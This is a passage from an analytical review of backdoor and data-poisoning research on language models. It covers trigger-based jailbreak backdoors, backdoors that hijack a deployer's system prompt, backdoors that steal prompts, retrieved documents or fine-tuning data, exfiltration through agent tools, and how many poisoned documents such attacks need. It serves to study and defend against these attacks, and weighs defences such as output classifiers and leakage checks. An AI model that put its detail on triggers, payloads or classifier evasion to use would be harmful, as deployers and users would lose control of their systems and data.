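These results seem to contradict Rando and Tramèr, who also tried supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned 7B models on datasets with 5% and 10% poisoned data, which had been enough for a universal backdoor in the full pipeline. Fine-tuning alone did not produce one, and they concluded that reinforcement learning made the backdoor generalise. Yet after fine-tuning alone, the models of Souly and colleagues complied with requests that were not in their training data.

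The amount of poison can't explain the difference. A poisoning rate of 5% means about 2,100 conversations, far more than the 100 that were enough for the Llama model. But the two experiments differed in other ways:

| | Rando and Tramèr, fine-tuning only | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA-2-7B, with no safety training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, already trained to refuse |
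| Answers after the trigger | Whichever answer the original annotator had rejected | Harmful answers that a grader had checked |
| Answers to harmful questions without the trigger | Whichever answer the original annotator had preferred | Explicit refusals, equal in number to the poisoned examples |
| Measurement | Average score from a reward model | Share of replies that complied |

Rando and Tramèr's model may have received a less distinct training signal. The rejected answer in an old preference pair isn't necessarily compliant and may be only slightly worse than the preferred one. Even a good reward model agreed with the annotators on only about three pairs in four. If the triggered and untriggered answers are often similar, training on next-token prediction does little to make the model's answers depend on the trigger. The reward model had an easier task because it was given both answers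 to each prompt and only had to learn which one to prefer.

The starting model probably also matters. A chat model has already learned to distinguish complying from refusing, so the poisoned data only has to link the trigger to complying. A model fresh from pre-training has to learn to refuse and, at the same time, to make an exception for the trigger.

*Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (2023) supports this idea. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13b-chat, a safety-trained relative of the models Rando and Tramèr used, on 20 harmful questions and 600 harmless examples. They paired each harmful question with an answer when the trigger was present and a refusal when it was absent. With the most effective trigger, the model complied with more than 90% of the harmful questions in AdvBench, a standard test set. The training questions also came from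 AdvBench, so this is weaker evidence of universality than a test on a different collection would be. But it suggests that the 2023 failure was not a limitation of Llama 2 in general.

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a chat model can learn to comply with harmful requests without learning harmful answers. Its poisoned examples paired the trigger with a single word of agreement and contained no harmful answers. When the trigger was present, fine-tuned Llama models often answered unseen harmful requests in full, with attack success rates of up to about 80%. GPT-3.5 usually wrote the word of agreement and stopped. It did comply in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, where the training data included harmful answers, so the starting model and the data both seem to matter.

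*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes a GPT-3.5 Turbo model trained on 100 harmful answers with a trigger and 100 refusals without one. The model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of test requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it. When the researchers mixed harmful answers with safety examples but used no trigger, the rate was only 23.0%. Plausibly, the harmful and safety examples counteract each other unless a trigger lets the model tell them apart.

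All of this is inferred from experiments that differed in several respects. A direct test would fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version on the same carefully checked data, then repeat the comparison with the old preference data. Until then, the relative importance of the starting model and the data remains uncertain. The later results do show that a universal backdoor can be planted without reinforcement learning.

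### Whose rules the backdoor breaks

The backdoors discussed so far bypass the developer's refusals, but a deployer may also have its own rules. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a backdoor that lets users escape those rules. In the paper's scenario, called SHIP, a dishonest provider plants the backdoor in a base model, and a user obtains the trigger, perhaps by buying it. The deployer, who is the victim, fine-tunes the model and adds a system prompt without knowing about the backdoor or its trigger.

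Their example is a mathematics tutor. If a student asks how to start a vegetable garden on a balcony, the tutor replies that gardening is outside its expertise. If the question contains the trigger, a few words in a particular order, the tutor explains how to choose a container. The answer is harmless, but the deployer is paying for a service it did not intend to offer.

Yan and colleagues tested two kinds of system prompt on five models released in 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2 and Mistral. "Context" prompts limited the model to a role, as with the tutor, while "ethics" prompts told it to avoid harmful content. The system prompts used to plant the context backdoor differed from those in the test, so the model had to learn to disregard such instructions in general. The results below are for a three-part trigger, after the deployer had fine-tuned the model on clean examples of the desired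 behaviour.

| | Context prompts | Ethics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 88–98% | 84–100% |
| Clean accuracy | 94–99% | 100% |
| Success of a plain request to ignore the system prompt | 0.5–9% | 0% |

The last row is meant to show that the user needs the trigger, but the comparison is weak because a user who wanted free gardening advice could try many other wordings. The trigger was also less precise for context prompts. On Llama 2, incomplete or wrongly ordered versions worked about 14% of the time.

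Whether the tutor has a jailbreak backdoor depends on whether refusals required by the deployer count, or only those trained in by the developer. The model would otherwise have refused the gardening question, so the case fits a literal definition. But a developer testing for dangerous answers would have no reason to object to an answer about gardening, and could find the base model safe even though it was useless for enforcing a deployer's limits. It is clearer to treat SHIP as a jailbreak backdoor against the deployer, and to say separately whether it also defeats the developer's safety training. The cases with ethics prompts come closer to defeating that training, because the prompts forbid things that most developers also forbid.

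### Are ordinary jailbreaks good enough?

For many models, an attacker has little reason to poison the training data months or years in advance, because the right prompt can jailbreak the model anyway. Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in December 2025 that every frontier model his team had tested could be jailbroken, and that models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

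The effort needed to jailbreak a model varies widely. Davies described models for which finding a jailbreak took ten minutes, and models from six months later for which it took seven hours. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its testers could break Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 that would cost under about $14,000. An attacker is unlikely to plant a backdoor to save $300, but might plant one to get repeated access to either of the more resistant models.

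A model that is expensive to jailbreak can still be jailbroken. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The cost of a backdoor is harder to estimate. Planting the poison may be cheap, but the attacker has to do it long before knowing whether it will work. If it does, each further use costs almost nothing, and a buyer of the trigger needs no skill.

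A working backdoor is also more reliable than a jailbreak search. Franco (2026) ran automated jailbreak searches against two frontier models, and the most effective one broke Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of harmful requests and Fable 5 on at most 6.1%. Across the whole study, the searches drew 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, many within one or two refinements, so neither model was safe from a persistent attacker. But an attacker who needs an answer to one particular question would much prefer the 96% that Souly and colleagues obtained with a backdoor. The comparison favours the backdoor, since their figure comes from a small model with no safeguards around it, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a frontier system.

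A developer that learns of an ordinary jailbreak can train the model to resist it, but attackers can then search for another. A backdoor can remain useful for as long as its trigger is secret, because training against known jailbreaks may not affect it. A developer that discovers the trigger can filter it out of incoming messages, though the filter would also have to catch variants, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often activate the backdoor. The attacker can't then produce a replacement without poisoning a new model. Every use of the trigger also leaves a copy in the developer's logs, which gives the attacker a reason to use it sparingly.

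On balance, the objection holds for models with weak safeguards or public weights. It is less convincing for the best-defended commercial models, but a backdoor in one of those would still have to get past any safeguards outside the model.

### What an output classifier can block

One such safeguard is an output classifier, a second model that checks the chatbot's answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It can work even if nobody knows the trigger or that a backdoor exists, because instructions for making a bomb are the same text whether the user obtained them with a role-play, an optimised string or the word "SUDO".

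None of the studies discussed here tested a deployed classifier, so its value against jailbreak backdoors is inferred. Rando and Tramèr came close to demonstrating it on a small scale. To measure how harmful their chat models had become, they removed the trigger from each prompt and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. The reward model gave lower scores to the backdoored answers, although it had not been trained to recognize the trigger.

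The experiment also shows why the classifier needs separate training data. The poisoned reward model also judged harmfulness, and 212 reversed ratings were enough to make it rate harmful answers above harmless ones when the trigger was present. If a developer trained its classifier on the same ratings, the attacker could corrupt both the chatbot and the classifier. Giving the classifier only the answer, without the user's message, would keep a trigger in the prompt from reaching it, but would also leave it less context for judging borderline answers.

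Classifiers have become a substantial obstacle to ordinary jailbreaks. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues note that recent classifier-based systems survived thousands of hours of attempts by human testers, and present an automated attack that evades the strongest safeguards in commercial use. The owner of a backdoor would probably also need a way to evade the classifier, because the trigger makes the chatbot cooperate but doesn't change what the classifier detects. However, a cooperative chatbot might disguise its answer on request, for example by writing it in code, which a chatbot that still refused would not do.

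Suppose a backdoor works on 96% of triggered requests and the classifier stops 95% of the harmful answers. If the two rates are independent, 0.96 × 0.05 = 4.8% of requests succeed. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.952²⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are correlated, because a classifier that recognises one answer will probably recognise a slightly different version of it. Repeated blocks also give the developer a reason to examine the account, and it would find the same odd string in every message.

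The classifier can block only what it has learned to classify as harmful. It would allow the mathematics tutor's gardening advice, so a deployer worried about SHIP would need a separate check that answers stay on topic. The classifier also protects only the services that run it. Someone who downloads a backdoored model and runs it privately can leave the classifier out.

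## Prompt-stealing backdoors

A prompt-stealing backdoor makes the model copy out whatever is in its context, confidential or not. The text to be stolen may not exist yet when the attacker plants the poison, so the poisoned examples have to teach a general rule of copying the context, and almost any text can be used to teach it. In the 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, each example was an ordinary request followed by the trigger and then the same request again. The examples contain nothing harmful, and the researchers expect most data filters to let them through.

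The payload is also easy for the model to produce. Any model that can quote a document or correct a paragraph can already copy text, so the poisoned data only has to link this ability to a trigger. A jailbreak backdoor instead requires the model to write a coherent answer to a request that its developer trained it to refuse.

### The 2024 pre-training experiment

Zhang and colleagues used OLMo's design and software to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of OLMo's full training data. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of these 100 billion tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then post-trained every model on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation. The backdoor may have survived post-training because nothing in safety training discourages copying.

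They tested the backdoor on instructions from a collection they had not used in the poisoned data, adding the trigger and measuring how much of each instruction the model repeated. They compared this with how much unpoisoned models repeated in response to a handcrafted extraction prompt, a message written to get a model to repeat its instructions.

Their leakage score depends on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the prompt p and the reply y. This is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side:

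leakage(p, y) = length of LCS(p, y) / length of p

Suppose a shop's system prompt is "Never offer a discount above twelve percent to new customers", and each of its ten words is one token. The model replies, "Never offer new customers a discount above ten percent." The longest common subsequence is "never offer a discount above percent", which has six tokens, so the score is 6/10 = 60%. The words "new customers" appear in both texts but don't count, because they come earlier in the reply than in the prompt.

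This reply scores 60% although it gets the only valuable detail wrong. The reply "Twelve percent" would score just 20%, yet it would give a customer all the information they wanted. The score measures how much text has leaked, not how much harm the leak does. Text the model adds doesn't lower the score either. For example, in one published sample, the 7B model repeats a long instruction and then continues with a sentence of its own.

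An attacker can usually ask more than once, so Zhang and colleagues also report the highest score among ten replies to the same prompt:

best-of-ten leakage = max(leakage(p, y₁), …, leakage(p, y₁₀))

If nine replies score 20% and one is a perfect copy, the average is 28% but the best-of-ten score is 100%. A real attacker can't calculate the scores without the prompt, so they have to work out which of the ten replies is the copy. Text that recurs across several replies is a reasonable clue.

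In models above 1 billion parameters, the backdoor leaked more than the handcrafted prompt drew from clean models, but in the 604M model it leaked slightly less. Leakage through the backdoor also grew faster with repeated sampling, possibly because a clean model tends to fail on a given prompt in the same way each time, while a backdoor that works only on some attempts will eventually produce a full copy.

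Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable because they learn such patterns more easily. But they trained only one model for each combination of size and attack, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the trend.

The comparison with handcrafted prompts may also unfairly favor the backdoor. Handcrafted prompts depend on the model following instructions, and these models had seen only a twentieth of the usual training data, so a better-trained clean model might have leaked more. The questions in the poisoned documents and the clean fine-tuning data also came from the same public collection, an overlap an outside attacker could not rely on. It isn't clear whether this helped or weakened the backdoor.

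### From user instructions to system prompts

In that test, the stolen instruction and the trigger were in the same user message. A system prompt is in a separate message, and many developers train their models to give it priority over user messages. The experiment therefore shows that a backdoor planted in pre-training can make a finished chatbot repeat text the user has just typed and already knows. The claim that it would also reveal a deployer's hidden instructions is an inference. The example of the secret "1234" illustrates the attacker's goal and is not a model's output.

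Wen, Russinovich and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *MetaBackdoor* (2026). They planted a backdoor by poisoning fine-tuning data with ten common system prompts, then tested it on realistic system prompts the model had never seen. They counted a leak only if the reply contained the whole system prompt exactly.

The trigger was unusual because it was the length of the input, with a threshold of 64 tokens, rather than a particular word. The model learned this threshold only approximately, leaking the prompt in 15% of trials at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and 100% from 67. It also reproduced system prompts made of random characters, though less accurately. It could not have guessed these from familiar prompts, so it must have been copying them from its context.

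When the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted articles as accurately as one built from a clean base, so a deployer who checked only its accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

This attacker was in a stronger position than the author of a web page, because the poison went into fine-tuning data and the attacker knew its format. This version of the backdoor would also be easy to notice, because 64 tokens is roughly 50 English words and ordinary users would trigger it many times a day. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a model that has learned to copy a few system prompts will copy others. Neither study tested the full attack, in which poisoned web text would lead a post-trained chatbot to reveal a separate system prompt.

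### Other attacks that extract text

Several other attacks make a model reveal text that somebody wanted to keep private. They differ in where that text is and in whether the attacker interfered with training.

| Attack | Where the stolen text is | What the attacker taught the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt extraction | The context | Nothing |
| Prompt-stealing backdoor | The context | To copy its context |
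| Extraction of training data | The weights | Nothing |
| Backdoor theft of fine-tuning data | The weights, after a later developer has fine-tuned the model | To recite questions from its training |

Ordinary prompt extraction exploits a model's tendency to follow user requests even when they conflict with the system prompt. Developers can reduce that tendency by training the model to prioritize system instructions. Such training may have little effect on a backdoor, because the model learned its response to the trigger separately.

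Training data can be extracted because models memorise some of the text they are trained on, and an attacker can sometimes get them to recite it. A deployer decides most of what goes into the context, but can't prevent this extraction by editing the system prompt, because the memorised text is in the weights.

### Theft of a later developer's fine-tuning data

The last attack in the table combines a backdoor with memorisation. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who trains a model to recite questions from its training data in response to a special instruction, then publishes its weights. A developer fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers and puts it online. When the attacker sends the instruction to the new service, the model recites the developer's questions.

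The questions are often the valuable part of such a dataset. An attacker who has them can use another model to write the answers, but guessing the questions from nothing would be much harder.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets in place of private data. In realistic conditions, where the attacker knew nothing about the dataset, they recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. In ideal conditions, where the attacker knew which words the questions began with and how many began with each, they recovered up to 94.9% from the largest model.

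The attack requires many requests, which a deployer could notice or limit. In the realistic setting, the researchers drew 2,000 replies for each opening word they tried, so trying even 50 opening words would take about 100,000 requests.

The theft depends on a setting, used by several popular fine-tuning tools, that trains the model to predict each question as well as its answer. The model then memorises the questions, and the backdoor lets an attacker extract them. The table shows the average match ratio, as a percentage, under several countermeasures. This ratio measures how much of a reply matches a real question from the first token onwards.

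| Countermeasure | Effect on the match ratio | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its training questions and compare the result with a clean model | 17.6% for the backdoored model, 11.5% for the clean one | The difference disappeared when the attacker's instruction had a quite different wording |
| Fine-tune for longer | Rose from 10.5% after one epoch to 62.9% after ten | Makes the theft easier |
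| Add noise during training (differential privacy) | Fell from 50.9% to about 1% | Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6% |
| Train only on the answers | Fell from 29.8% to 5.2% | Tested on one model and one dataset |

Longer fine-tuning doesn't prevent the theft, because the model memorises the private questions more thoroughly with every pass. Differential privacy prevents it, but also stops the model from learning much of what the developer wanted to teach it.

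Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they investigated was satisfactory. They present the change in the last row as an explanation of why the attack works, but it also looks like the best available defence. With this change, the match ratio was 5.2%, lower than the 13.4% they measured in a model with no backdoor whose developer had trained it on the questions. They did not report how the change affects the finished model's quality, and it would not protect the answers. Still, a developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model on private data can usually make this change with one setting.

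This backdoor seems better suited to stealing readable questions than random strings such as passwords. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* that it recovered none of the credentials they had hidden in three datasets. Their own attack, which uses malicious code instead of poisoned data, recovered over 98%.

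### The objection that system prompts leak anyway

An attacker who wants a system prompt may not need a backdoor. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They used extraction prompts from public security forums and sent each one ten times. In total, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked their system prompts, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms.

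When developers did not confirm a leak, the researchers accepted it if at least seven of the ten replies contained consistent text and two reviewers agreed. Some leaks may therefore be inexact, but the leak rate is too high for that to change the conclusion.

Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, avoided this uncertainty by writing the system prompt themselves. It contained a random 16-character code and an instruction never to reveal the code in any form. An AI agent, guided by a human researcher, extracted the code from 296 of 363 models. Another 50 had not leaked it by the end of the study, and the researchers discarded the remaining 17. The study included many cheap and specialised models and counted a model as leaking after a single leak, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably an attacker could extract a secret from any one of them.

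*Just Ask* (2026) reports extracting prompts from frontier models and concludes that prompt secrecy is "not achievable with current technology". Many prompts are already public. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) collects 407 leaked, reconstructed or officially published system prompts from 62 vendors. Most of the text concerns routine matters such as how to use tools, so the theft of a typical prompt may do its owner little harm.

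The objection is largely convincing for system prompts, since few attackers would poison a training corpus to obtain something that a message copied from a forum will probably reveal. A backdoor might still be useful against a model that resists such messages, but none of these studies compared the two methods on a well-defended commercial model.

The objection is weaker for retrieved documents. In *RAGLeak*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built question-answering systems that gave a model three documents with every question. They compared an injected instruction to reveal the documents with a backdoor that made the model copy them. The table gives the share of test questions on which the output overlapped substantially with the retrieved text, across three small models.

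| Retrieved documents | Clean model, no attack | Clean model, injected instruction | Backdoored model, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0–1% | 3–10% | 94–100% |
| Company emails | 0% | 32–58% | 63–72% |
| Source code | 40–44% | 52–67% | 87–97% |

The backdoor did better on all three kinds of document, and the difference was greatest for the medical conversations, which are the most sensitive. But the attacker had a considerable advantage, because they had trained the model themselves on data that was 40% poisoned by default, and the injected instruction was a simple request. A persistent attacker with better prompts would probably have narrowed the gap. The figures for source code also need a correction, because even a legitimate answer often repeats code from the documents.

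### What a deployer can do without finding the backdoor

One precaution that works whether or not a model contains a backdoor is to keep secrets out of its context. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", as Serpa and colleagues note, and warns against storing passwords or access keys in one.

Some developers still put access secrets in their prompts. Yang and colleagues found them in 1.6% of the leaked prompts. One popular travel-planning application included the key to a commercial map service, so anybody who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The developer could have kept the key from the model by storing it in ordinary software that calls the map service for the model.

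Business rules are harder to remove because the model may need them to do its work. A company whose booking assistant negotiates prices could move the lowest acceptable price into a separate program that returns only a yes or a no for each offer the model submits. A customer could still estimate the limit by making many offers, but a copy of the context would not reveal it. The same approach works for documents if the software retrieves only those the current user is allowed to read, because the context then contains nothing the user could not have asked for openly.

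Telling the model to keep its instructions secret offers much less protection. About 52% of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues studied already told the model to do so. Such an instruction seems unlikely to work better against a backdoor, which an attacker has trained the model to obey.

Unlike the attacker, a deployer has the system prompt, so it can also compare each reply with the prompt before sending it and block any whose leakage score exceeds a chosen limit. This check doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it works equally well against ordinary extraction. In tests by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, a similarity detector blocked every successful leak in which the model had copied or paraphrased the documents.

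Such a check looks for similar wording, so it can miss text that the model has transformed into another form. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained the backdoor to transform the text, the same detector stopped almost none of the leaks. The check can also miss short secrets. If a system prompt has 1,000 tokens and a reply reveals a 20-token access key, the leakage score is only 2%. A deployer who can't remove such a key should also search for that exact string. An attacker might obtain a long prompt in small pieces, each below the limit.

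A stricter limit would catch more leaks but also block more legitimate replies. For source code, even clean models gave answers that overlapped with the retrieved documents enough to count as leaks 40–44% of the time. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared seven defences for system prompts. Output detection protected the prompts better than added instructions did, but it made the applications less useful. The check is therefore more practical for a system prompt that the assistant has no reason to quote than for documents it is supposed to quote.

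Backdoored assistants can also leak stolen text outside the visible reply, because many of them can send emails, call other programs or fetch web pages. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that sends user data to an attacker's server in requests that resemble ordinary searches. In another test by Wen and colleagues, the backdoor was triggered by the growing length of a conversation and made the model write a command to email the conversation to an outside address. The model produced the command with the correct text in 75% of the 32 conversations that exceeded 700 tokens. The researchers checked only the first 30 tokens of each copy, and they did not assume that the software would carry out every command.

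In that case, the user was the victim and had done nothing unusual, and a check on the chat window would have found nothing. A deployer whose assistant can use tools needs to apply the same comparison to everything the model sends through them. The deployer can also limit the addresses the assistant may contact, or ask the user to confirm before the assistant sends anything to a new one.

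## How much poisoned data an attack needs

Researchers state an attacker's budget either as a poisoning rate, the poisoned share of all training data, or as a poison count, the number of poisoned documents or examples. Let D be the number of documents in a training set and N the number an attacker needs to poison. The two views are then:

rate view: N = r × D, where r is a fixed share

count view: N = k, where k is a fixed number

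If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the training data, a larger corpus is harder to poison. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues assumed, an attacker would need a billion poisoned tokens for every trillion in the corpus. If an attack instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus is no harder to poison, and it gives the attacker more places to put them. Anthropic calls the percentage assumption unrealistic for large models because it implies volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

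Their 2024 experiment trained every size of model on the same amount of data, so the results could not show which of the two views is right. A proper test has to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while varying the amount of clean data.

### The pre-training experiments of 2025

Souly and colleagues ran that test on models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes good use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in all.

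The payload was gibberish. The researchers had each model continue ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token | earlier tokens))

A rise in perplexity of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. Souly and colleagues tested nothing in between, so 250 is the smallest number they found to work, and the true minimum may be lower.

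The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The 13B model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The table compares this budget with a 0.1% rate for documents of the same length.

| Model | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Poisoned tokens at a 0.1% rate | Documents at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
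| 600M | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 12 million | about 7,000 |
| 2B | 40 billion | 0.001% | 40 million | about 24,000 |
| 7B | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 140 million | about 83,000 |
| 13B | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 260 million | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the 0.1% budget is about 600 times what the attack needed. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents. By then the 13B model had processed about 20 times as much clean text as the 600M model.

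In this series, however, model size and clean data grew together. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, so the increase in model size could have offset some of the dilution of the poison by extra clean text. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against a large effect of this kind, but they cover only a fourfold range at two model sizes. The jailbreak fine-tuning experiments cover a hundredfold range on one model. The curve Souly and colleagues fitted to those results implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only three or four, though they caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

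The question matters most for small models trained on very large corpora. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would use 1,250 tokens per parameter, about 30 times the highest ratio in these pre-training runs. The count may still hold, but the experiments didn't test ratios that high.

### Density and order

Souly and colleagues studied how the arrangement of poisoned data affects learning using Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. This payload is less crude than gibberish because the model has to keep writing coherent text.

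A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. The researchers poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, making 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in each poisoned batch malicious. The number of clean batches between poisoned ones made little difference to the attack's success. In longer runs with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

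The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that it has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps (weight updates) on poisoned data. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 examples, so about 1,000 poisoned examples would be spread over ten steps at 10% density but only two at 50%. The model processes all the examples in a step before its weights change, so what it learns from one cannot affect how it processes the others. The researchers expect density to matter little in a real attack, where few poisoned documents would share a batch.

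They also tested whether the amount of clean data that comes first matters. They took checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's training and trained each on a few batches of only poisoned examples, at the same learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment). All three learned the backdoor well after about four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean data as the first. Four full batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, but they give the model only four training steps.

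The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant as clean data grows, but in fine-tuning it varied with the training settings. Twenty poisoned examples could plant a jailbreak backdoor at the start of training but not at the end, after the model had trained on clean examples. The researchers had no good explanation for this. The number also depended on the learning rate. To make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages on more than 80% of triggered prompts, they needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.

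### Harder payloads

Souly and colleagues measured two simple payloads, gibberish and German output, in pre-training before any realistic post-training. They could not measure a jailbreak backdoor then because the model had not yet learned to refuse. They list prompt stealing among the payloads measurable during pre-training, but they did not test it. Zhang and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens for their prompt-stealing backdoor, so their result provides no evidence that a few hundred documents would be enough.

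The two studies do roughly agree on how much poisoned data the gibberish payload needs. Zhang and colleagues found that it survived post-training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens in their corpus, which is little more than twice the 420,000 tokens in the later study.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also argues that a 250-document gibberish attack makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data in a frontier model. Two experiments with harmful commands as the payload support this caution.

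In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to add a command that uploads the user's credentials whenever the system date is in 2026. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, and 750 were not enough even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate.

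This supports the count view for a harder payload, but the attack needed more than the 100 poisoned examples that were enough for a jailbreak backdoor in Llama. The models and training methods also differed, so the payload may not explain the whole gap. The number of clean examples ranged only from 795 to 3,181, a much narrower test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues. Chance mattered a great deal near the threshold, where four runs with the same numbers of examples and almost the same training loss had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

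*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 poisoned documents in pre-training, ten times the number in the gibberish attack, to teach a 4B model to run an attacker's command. After post-training, the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, compared with 20.0% at a 0.1% poisoning rate, or about half a million documents. Each figure comes from a single model and reflects both how well the model learned the backdoor and how much of it survived post-training. Even so, the attack was much weaker with 2,500 documents. At the 0.1% rate, success rose with model size from 0.6B to 4B, so these results give no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

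These counts include only poison that reaches the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied text that outsiders post in the public discussion sections of web pages, and estimated how much malicious content would remain after crawling and data curation. Because developers discard part of what they crawl, an attacker may have to post many more than 250 documents to get 250 into a model's training data.

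### Where the rate still matters

Poison without a trigger can follow a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law:

increase ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants fitted to the results, and they varied with model size and training length. In this formula, adding clean data lowers ε and reduces the damage, as the rate view predicts.

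A plausible reason for the difference is that the model also learns from clean data how to handle the inputs that general damage affects. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere in the clean data, so few clean examples counteract the poison. If so, planting a false belief about a common subject would probably take more poison as the corpus grew, because the corpus would also contain more correct statements about that subject.

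Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, explain mathematically why small poisoning rates can be enough. They analysed a very simple classifier and calculated how strong a trigger has to be when a fraction π of one class is poisoned. If the model uses only fixed features of its input, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength is proportional to π^(−1/4). Reducing the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger about 3 times stronger if the model can learn the new feature, compared with 10 times stronger if it can't.

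The paper describes this as consistent with the near-constant count, but the theory explains only part of that result. If an attacker kept the count fixed while the clean data grew a hundredfold, the theory would still require a stronger trigger, whereas Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger. "Strength" also has no obvious equivalent for a string of text.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

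On both views, adding clean data either weakens a backdoor or leaves it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made the backdoor stronger. In one experiment, they told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German.

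Next they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture responded in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone produced German in at most 4% of answers.

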